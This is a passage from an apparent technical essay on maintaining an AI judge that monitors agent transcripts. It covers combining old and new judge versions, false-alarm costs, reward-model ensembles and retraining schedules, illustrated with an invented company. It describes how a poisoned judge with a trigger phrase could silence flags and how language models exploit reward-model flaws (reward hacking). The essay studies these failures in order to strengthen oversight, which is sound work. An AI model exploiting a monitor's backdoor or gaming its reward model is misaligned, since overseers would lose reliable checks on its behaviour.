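{false alarms of the pair} = {false alarms of old} ∩ {false alarms of new} ⊆ {false alarms of old}

The pair can't raise more false alarms than the old judge, so the 2% rate from validation is an upper limit for the kinds of clean transcript tested then. On current traffic, the pair would raise about 900 false alarms a month. But a violation now gets through if either judge misses it, and a poisoned new judge would stop the pair from flagging anything whenever its trigger phrase appeared.

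Requiring both versions to agree suits cases where the supervisor acts on its own and a wrong action does more damage than a miss. For example, a company might stop a hospital's scheduling agent automatically only if both versions flag it, and ask a person to decide if only one does.

Both limits hold if a person reviews every disagreement and always decides correctly. The only remaining errors are violations that both judges miss and clean cases that both flag. The invented company's judges disagree on about 4,000 transcripts a month, which would take people 667 hours to read at ten minutes each. The company already sends flagged transcripts to reviewers, so under the either-flags rule they would see all these disagreements anyway, along with the transcripts that both judges flag.

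People don't always decide correctly, however, as Anthropic's study of permission requests showed. Reviewers may do better when they know a judge has flagged something, but they may dismiss a flag more readily if they see that the newer judge disagreed. The company should therefore hide which judge raised each flag.

### What each extra version costs

Suppose two judges each raise 2,000 false alarms on 100,000 clean transcripts, and half of each judge's false alarms are also the other's. Under the either-flags rule, the total is

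2,000 + 2,000 − 1,000 = 3,000

Reading the extra 1,000 false alarms takes about 167 hours a month. If the judges shared no false alarms, the total would be 4,000, and if they shared all of them, it would stay at 2,000.

The number of false alarms a third judge adds depends on why the first two overlap. Each new version might share half its false alarms with the versions already in use and add 1,000 of its own. Or there might be 4,000 borderline transcripts, each of which every version has an independent 50% chance of flagging. Two versions would then also share 1,000 false alarms, but *k* versions together would raise 4,000(1 − 2⁻ᵏ), so the third would add only 500.

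| Versions in use | Each adds 1,000 new false alarms | All draw on the same 4,000 borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 3,750 |
| 12 | 13,000 | 4,000 |

The company can't distinguish these patterns using only the first two judges. It has to run a third and count how many false alarms are new. In the worse pattern, after a year of monthly updates without retiring a judge, a company would need about 2,170 hours of reading per month, which is full-time work for 13 or 14 people.

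The company can keep only the original judge and the latest one, because the pair's limit on misses requires just one well-validated judge in the group. When a later version passes an equally thorough validation on current violations, it can replace the original.

Before retiring the original, the company should count the violations that only the original flags. In the comparison on 10,000 transcripts, the original alone flagged two violations and 299 clean transcripts, about 200 of which used the library. If people skipped the transcripts that used the library, they would spend about eight hours reading about 50 false alarms for each violation that the new judge missed. Two violations are too few to trust that ratio, but the estimate will improve as the count grows each month. If the two judges together catch 300 violations and the original alone catches none of them, the 3/*n* rule puts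 the share that only the original catches below 1%.

That count can't rule out a backdoor that nobody has used yet. As a precaution, the company could keep running the original judge on a random 10% of transcripts, which would cost about a tenth as much as running it on all of them. If someone used the backdoor 20 times, the original judge would have an 88% chance of checking at least one of those transcripts.

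### Combining the scores of reward models

Combining verdicts doesn't help a developer who trains a language model on a supervisor's scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores *R*₁ to *R*ₖ from a group of reward models, known as an ensemble:

- the average of the scores
- the lowest score
- the average minus λ times the variance, which lowers the score when the models disagree

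With two versions, the variance is the square of half the difference between their scores. If the old version gives an answer 1 and the new version gives it 5, the average is 3, the lowest score is 1, and the penalised average with λ = 0.5 is also 1. A language model that had found a flaw in the new version would gain from it under the average, but not under the other two rules. The lowest score can never exceed the old version's score, much as the pair can never miss more than the old judge does alone.

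Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a much larger reward model took the place of human labellers. They also made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score or the penalised average never led to overoptimization, but using the plain average did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced overoptimization, and prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the language model ended up noticeably worse.

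Using four or five reward models together worked about equally well, but using three worked noticeably worse. An owner with only two supervisors, the old version and the new one, should therefore expect less protection than these experiments suggest.

Reward models in a group can also share their errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and model size. These scored almost the same on ordinary test data but diverged once a language model had trained against one of them. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed the most, and groups of them worked best. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen with a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models that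 shared pretraining and 90% with five that didn't.

Even the most varied groups of reward models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the group rewarded these changes, so no way of combining their scores could have prevented them.

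Most updates keep the same base model, so the old and new versions will probably share many errors. Changing the base model should make the two differ more, but it also gives people more disagreements to read.

Eisenstein and colleagues also point out a problem with taking the lowest score. A reward model trained only on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt without changing its preferences. Suppose the old version scores two answers 5 and 4, and the new version scores them 1 and 2. The lowest scores are 1 and 2, both from the new version, so the old one has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero. An owner who can't retrain the old version could instead subtract each version's average score over several answers to the same prompt.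 The problem doesn't arise for models trained on labels for single answers, such as "violation" or "clean".

### Averaging the weights

Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as putting several scoring layers on one shared model or giving that model several LoRA modules. In a comparison it cites, the LoRA modules worked better than the scoring layers against reward hacking, the behaviour that causes overoptimization.

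Averaging the weights instead gives a single model, which takes even less compute to run. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model on the same preference data. They varied the order of the data, the training settings and the exact starting checkpoint, then averaged the weights. A language model trained on the averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automatic measure of preference. The averaged model was also less affected by wrong labels. Each training run memorised them differently, so averaging the weights weakened this memorisation, whereas averaging the scores did not.

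Averaging successive versions may not remove poison, because the poisoned examples in the new version's data were put there deliberately and may all teach the same thing, and there are only two versions to average. The averaged model also has no guaranteed relation to the old one. It can miss violations that both versions catch, so the either-flags proof doesn't apply to it.

### Reward models from successive rounds

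Coste and colleagues left open whether groups of reward models help when developers keep retraining them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human labellers, chose the better answer.
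3. The researchers trained a new reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, on these choices.
4. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against the reward model.

They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds and scored the large model on 2,000 instructions that they had not used in training. The table compares ways of reusing earlier rounds.

| What the language model trained against | Result after four rounds |
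|---|---|
| One reward model trained on all the labels so far | Best overall |
| One trained on a sample from every round, no larger than one round's data | Slightly better than using only the latest labels |
| One trained on the latest labels only | Much better than the first round |
| The average score of all reward models so far | No significant gain over the latest model |
| One with the averaged weights of all reward models so far | About the same as the average score |
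| The lowest score of all reward models so far | Close to the best, but only with the larger reward models |

In the first round, training too long pushed the large model's score below zero. After four rounds, this no longer happened under any method of combining labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Using the average or the lowest of the versions' scores improved more than any other method when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters. By the fourth round, both methods came close to the results with pooled labels. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and even the larger one is tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that combining versions may work better with reward models of realistic size.

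Pooling's advantage may also come partly from the small amount of data in each round. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and each round in this experiment supplied only 1,000. Pooling four rounds gives one model 4,000. An owner with 50,000 comparisons from each round might gain much less from pooling.

A group of successive versions may work less well than a group trained on the same data. Coste and colleagues' five reward models were about equally good and differed mainly by chance, so averaging cancelled some of their errors. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the first reward model had learned only from answers by the untrained language model. By the fourth round it was judging unfamiliar answers, but it still counted as much as the newest model. Wolf and colleagues note that their reward models, unlike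 those in the earlier studies, learned from very different data.

Averaging the weights may also have worked less well because Wolf and colleagues started their reward models' scoring layers at random, whereas Ramé and colleagues started every model with the same scoring layer, fitted in advance. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single training run, which are more like successive versions of a supervisor. The results were worse because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar to each other.

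A language model may return to a flaw that the first reward model penalised but the latest one no longer does. Using the lowest score from all the versions would catch it. Pooling the old and new labels addresses the cause, since the new reward model then learns from the old examples too. Owners should therefore train each new version on all their labels, after correcting any that no longer fit the rules, and keep the old version mainly to protect against faults in the new one.

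Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the language model and found that going back to the original model every round was the most reliable. When they continued from the previous round's model, it didn't recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Replacing a faulty supervisor may not be enough to repair a model that has already trained on that supervisor's scores.

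### Choosing a version for each case

An owner might do better than any fixed rule by using the old version on cases where the new one is likely to have got worse, and the new version otherwise. This requires predicting negative flips. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a way to do so across six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions, maths and programming tasks. The table shows some of the flip rates, as a share of the cases that the old version got right.

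| Update | Test | Negative flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths (GSM8K) | 2.6% | +3.1 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Programming (MBPP) | 10.1% | +2.2 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Programming (HumanEval) | 25.4% | +18.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 29.3% | +2.1 points |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition maths (MATH) | 55.2% | +1.8 points |

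The highest rates are partly due to weak old models. Mistral 0.2 solved only 449 of the competition problems analyzed, and its successor failed 248 of those. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to answer without reasoning first, so some of the old version's correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

Sheng and Lu tested warning signals from a single version of the model, such as the new version's confidence in its answer, and signals that compare the two versions, such as how differently they rate the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough on school maths. Comparisons between versions helped more often on competition maths and programming, but the best signal changed from one update to the next. Combining several comparison signals rarely beat the best one alone.

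The signals were also much weaker when nobody knew whether the old answer was right, which is always the owner's situation in live use. On MMLU-Pro, among cases that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence ranked a flip above a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time. Among all cases, this fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, and reported three examples.

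| Update and test | Flips repaired, comparing versions | Flips repaired, using confidence | Change in accuracy, comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school maths | 26.7% (12 of 45) | 40.0% (18 of 45) | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% (8 of 26) | 15.4% (4 of 26) | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% (5 of 17) | 0.0% (0 of 17) | +1.8 points |

Random selection would repair about 10% of the flips, so the signals carried some information. But going back to the old model also loses answers that the new one had corrected, and in two of the three examples this loss cancelled or outweighed the benefit. The gain in the third was about three problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so an owner choosing in advance would probably do worse.

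None of these models was working as a judge. Part of the problem is easier with a judge that has two possible verdicts, because the company can run both versions and find every case where they disagree. It still needs to know which version is right, and the signals in these experiments were only weak evidence of that. A poisoned judge might also be very confident in exactly the verdicts the attacker wanted.

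The company can choose between the judges more safely when it has a specific reason to trust one of them. For example, it knows the old judge is wrong about the library's setup call, so a written rule can cover that case. When the company can't explain a disagreement, it has no good basis for choosing automatically, so a person should read the transcript.

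## Deciding how often to update

The invented company could update its judge every month, once a year, or only when something goes wrong. Each update costs money, but outdated verdicts do more harm the longer the company waits.

### Balancing the two costs

Let *C* be the cost of one validated update, including training, labels, tests and rollout. Suppose that outdated verdicts cost nothing just after an update, and that their monthly cost then grows by *a* each month. After *t* months they cost *at* a month, so over an interval of *T* months they cost

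∫₀ᵀ *at* d*t* = *aT*²/2

Adding one update and dividing by *T* gives

average monthly cost = *aT*/2 + *C*/*T*

The first term rises with *T* and the second falls. The total is lowest where its derivative, *a*/2 − *C*/*T*², is zero:

*T* = √(2*C*/*a*)

Suppose the company's judge makes 250 more errors each month than it did the month before. Most are false alarms, and each takes a reviewer ten minutes, which costs $20, so *a* is 250 × $20 = $5,000. If an update costs $40,000, the best interval is √(80,000/5,000) = 4 months.

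| Interval | Outdated verdicts, per month | Updates, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2,500 | $40,000 | $42,500 |
| 2 months | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 months | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 8 months | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 12 months | $30,000 | $3,300 | $33,300 |

An interval half or twice the best one costs only 25% more. This helps because *a* is hard to measure. An extra 250 errors raise the false-alarm rate by a quarter of a percentage point, while a monthly sample of 200 clean transcripts estimates that rate with a standard error of about one point. Even if the company's estimate of *a* is four times the true value, the interval it chooses will be half the best one.

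The company should update more often if validation is cheaper. If an update costs $10,000, the company should update every two months, and its total cost falls to $10,000 a month. If instead new reference documents prevent half of the growth in errors, the best interval between updates rises to almost six months.

The formula leaves out the delay before a new version takes over. The company's staged rollout takes three months to give a new version full authority, which adds about 3*a*, or $15,000 a month, whatever the interval. Shortening the rollout by a month would therefore save more than small changes to the interval, but it would leave less time for faults to appear.

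### When decay comes in jumps

Errors may also rise suddenly, as when agents start using a new library. Suppose the monthly cost of outdated verdicts jumps by $20,000 at random times, once every four months on average. That cost still grows by an average of $5,000 each month, so the best fixed interval remains four months and the total remains $20,000 a month. But if the company updates only after each jump, it pays $10,000 a month for updates and avoids the cost of waiting for the next scheduled one. This advantage disappears if false alarms trigger as many updates as real jumps, because updates then cost $20,000 a month.

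Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, gives a rule for uncertain cases: retrain if

P(shift) > cost of retraining / cost of waiting

The library causes about 1,900 extra false alarms a month, which cost $38,000. If the next update is three months away, waiting costs $114,000. The company should then update early if it thinks the rise has more than a 35% chance of lasting.

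Updating immediately can also be a mistake, because there may be little data on the new situation. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (2025) derives the best deployment times when each stable period lasts a random time. For a single deployment, the owner should keep collecting data as long as

improvement from another month's data × expected months until the next change > monthly saving from deploying now

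Suppose a new judge would already save a company $15,000 a month, and another month's data would increase that by $2,000 a month. If the company expects six more stable months, it should deploy now, because waiting a month for the data would gain $12,000 over those six months but lose $15,000 in savings.

### Research on retraining schedules

Researchers have tested several ways of deciding when to retrain, mostly on small classifiers. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) estimated the cost of keeping an old model from its errors on recent labelled cases similar to those it had to judge. It compared retraining when this cost passed a threshold with retraining at a fixed interval, using past data to choose both the threshold and the interval. The threshold method had a lower cost on seven of nine data streams. On electricity prices, it cost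 8% more than the best schedule in hindsight, while the fixed interval cost 64% more. Two standard drift detectors, which ignore the cost of retraining, cost 157% and 286% more.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of future versions. It uses a simple regression, fitted to earlier versions, to predict accuracy from a model's age and shifts in the data. The method retrains if doing so lowers the 95th percentile of the forecast total cost. On seven datasets, its total cost was 2% to 19% lower than that of retraining at a tuned fixed interval, and it was the best method on six. An owner planning a first update would have few earlier versions to fit the regression to.

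Regol and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the number of worthwhile updates in *N* periods, *N* − √(α/*L*). Here α is the cost of an update divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong, and *L* is the most the error rate can change with one period's difference in age. For the invented company, α is 0.02 and *L* is 0.0025, so the limit is nine updates a year. This rules out monthly updates but is well above the recommended three a year.

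Another approach is to keep an unreleased copy of the model up to date and measure how far it has moved from the version in use. Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, simulated this with a simple regression model. Retraining when the distance grew large enough beat a tuned calendar schedule in all 72 settings where the data shifted, and cost about a third less on average. When nothing shifted, the distance trigger led to 1.4 retrainings in 200 periods, compared with 47 under the calendar schedule. However, it did only slightly better than a trigger based on a running total of recent losses.

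The distance between the frozen model and the copy grew even when nothing else had changed, because the copy kept learning, so Katz had to correct for the frozen model's age. The hypothetical company would need a similar correction. It could count the disagreements between its judge and a newly trained one, then subtract the number that changing the random seed alone would cause.

Triggered updates help most when change is sudden. In *RCCDA*, Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025) updated models when their losses rose, raising the threshold after each update to stay within a budget. On two image datasets, these models were 6 to 18 percentage points more accurate than models updated on a fixed schedule with the same budget when change came in bursts or spikes, and 1.5 to 6.5 points more accurate when change was slower. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025),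 retraining only after a detected shift worked about as well as retraining at every interval.

Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, also report that a learned policy got better results with fewer updates. But this is weak evidence, because every policy they tested scored close to chance on balanced accuracy, which gives delayed and punctual flights equal weight.

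Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found the opposite in 3,933 runs. On synthetic data, with models frozen between updates, updating on a fixed schedule beat a trigger based on the error rate by 8.6 points after a sudden change and 9.8 after a gradual one. It beat a statistical drift detector by 9.0 and 16.0 points. The error trigger made most of its updates in response to noise before the real change, and the detector mostly failed to detect gradual change. Triggers did better than the schedule when the data switched back and forth, but the difference was not statistically significant.

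The disagreement probably comes from how the researchers set their triggers. Dasari gave each policy a fixed total of 5, 10 or 20 updates, so false triggers could use them all up. Piaseczny and colleagues used an update allowance that refills over time, and Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tuned their trigger to the costs. An owner who hasn't tested a trigger on past data is probably safer updating on a fixed schedule.

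In Dasari's experiments, letting the model learn from every case had the largest effect, and once the model did this, the update schedule hardly mattered. This approach doesn't suit a validated supervisor, because the supervisor would change before anyone could test the new version.

### A limit on rare, costly misses

The main objection to all these calculations is that an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that a miss on one kind of violation would cost the company $5 million. Let *q* be the chance that an update brings a hidden fault that leads to such a miss. Let *b* be the monthly growth in the chance of such a miss because the judge is out of date. When these chances are small,

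yearly chance of a disaster ≈ 12*q*/*T* + 6*bT*

With *q* = 0.2% and *b* = 0.01 percentage points, a four-month interval gives 0.6% + 0.24% = 0.84%. This adds an average of $3,500 a month to the company's costs, and including it in the formula lengthens the best interval only from 4 to 4.3 months.

A cap on the probability can change the decision much more. If the company accepts at most a 1% chance a year, any interval from about 3 to 14 months meets the cap. If it accepts only 0.5%, no interval does, because the lowest possible chance is about 0.76%. Freezing the judge removes the risk from updates, but the risk from outdated verdicts reaches 0.72% in the first year and keeps growing.

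The company can meet the 0.5% cap by updating and letting the old judge still flag violations, under the either-flags rule. If the old judge still catches this kind of violation, the first term becomes zero and the yearly chance at four months is 0.24%.

This protection costs $240,000 a year, because even if the company exempts the library's transcripts from the old judge, it has to read about 1,000 more false alarms a month. The protection lowers the risk of a disaster by 0.6 percentage points, so on average it pays for itself only if a disaster would cost more than $40 million. The company may still want the cap if it couldn't survive the loss. The protection also holds for any value of *q*, which the company can't measure.

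Regol and colleagues' method uses the 95th percentile, which offers some protection against bad outcomes but would not account for a disaster with a 1% chance. Piaseczny and colleagues enforce a strict limit on spending rather than on bad outcomes.

### Fixed dates or events

*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) shows that a fixed interval is a special case of a cost-based trigger, in which evidence against the current model builds up at a steady rate. An owner can combine the two by setting a maximum interval and updating sooner if certain events occur. Dasari proposes testing such combinations in future work.

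The release of a new agent is the easiest event to plan for, because the company can run its judge on the agent's transcripts beforehand. Katz recommends requiring less evidence of a shift around known changes. A new type of incident should also prompt a check, even if it has happened only once, because the monthly samples rarely include a miss. A measured rise in errors is the slowest signal, since it requires labels and sometimes a second sample.

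The company should monitor each kind of violation separately. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a test on online comments in which the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by about 3 percentage points. The rise triggered a separate monitor, but the monitor for overall change stayed below its threshold.

Updating in response to events can also give an attacker some control over the timing. Someone who can cause a burst of false alarms may be able to force an update just after supplying poisoned data. The company should therefore investigate each event and retrain only if it finds a good reason.

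Both kinds of schedule must allow for the time a rollout takes. In one of Dasari's settings, updates were scheduled every 500 steps but each took 520 steps to complete, so the system skipped every other update. The invented company would have the same problem if it tried to update every two months with a three-month rollout.

### Freezing or updating by default

*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) gives the usual argument for freezing, which is that automatic retraining can make a model worse on an important class while its average accuracy improves, and nobody may notice until the model makes a serious error. The paper proposes a fixed test that every new version must pass, but the test would become less reliable with repeated use.

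Freezing is the better default when change is slow, misses are severe, labels are scarce, and most new data comes from people or systems with a stake in the verdicts. An owner who freezes the supervisor can still make smaller changes. Sandoval and Topcu (*Regime-Conditional Verification*, 2026) added a component that corrects a safety classifier's likely errors without retraining it. In a study with ten attack campaigns, this repaired most episodes of drift, and they reserved fine-tuning for the rest.

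Updating is the better default when agents change quickly, most errors are easy to correct, and people with no stake in the verdicts can label plenty of randomly chosen cases. A judge that sorts routine complaints might meet these conditions. If agents change quickly and a miss would do severe harm, the owner should update but keep the old version's flags. If agents change quickly but the only new data comes from people with a stake in the verdicts, the owner should keep the supervisor frozen and have people review the new kinds of case until better data is available.

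The number of violations available for testing may matter more than the budget. Reviewers at the invented company confirm about 86 serious violations a month, so collecting 600 recent ones for a test takes seven months. If the company accepts an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate, it needs only 300, which takes three and a half months.

The company should work through this table from the top.

| Measure | Decision | Invented company |
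|---|---|---|
| Errors that documents, instructions or a new threshold would fix | Fix these first and leave them out of *a* | A documentation page clears 1,800 of the library's 2,000 false alarms |
| Share of new data from random samples with independent labels | Stay frozen if there is too little to train and test on | Enough, so it can update |
| Growth in the cost of the remaining errors (*a*) and cost of an update (*C*) | Plan an update every √(2*C*/*a*) months | 4 months |
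| Time from shadow running to full authority | Make the interval at least this long | 3 months |
| Violations needed for a test, divided by violations confirmed each month | Make the interval at least this long, or accept a weaker test | 300/86 = 3.5 months |
| Cost of waiting after a sudden rise, multiplied by the chance that the rise will last | Update early if this exceeds *C* | With the documentation page, the library costs about $7,000 over three months, so wait |
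| Yearly chance of a disastrous miss | If no interval meets the cap, keep the old version's flags | At a cap of 0.5%, update every 4 months and keep the old judge's flags |
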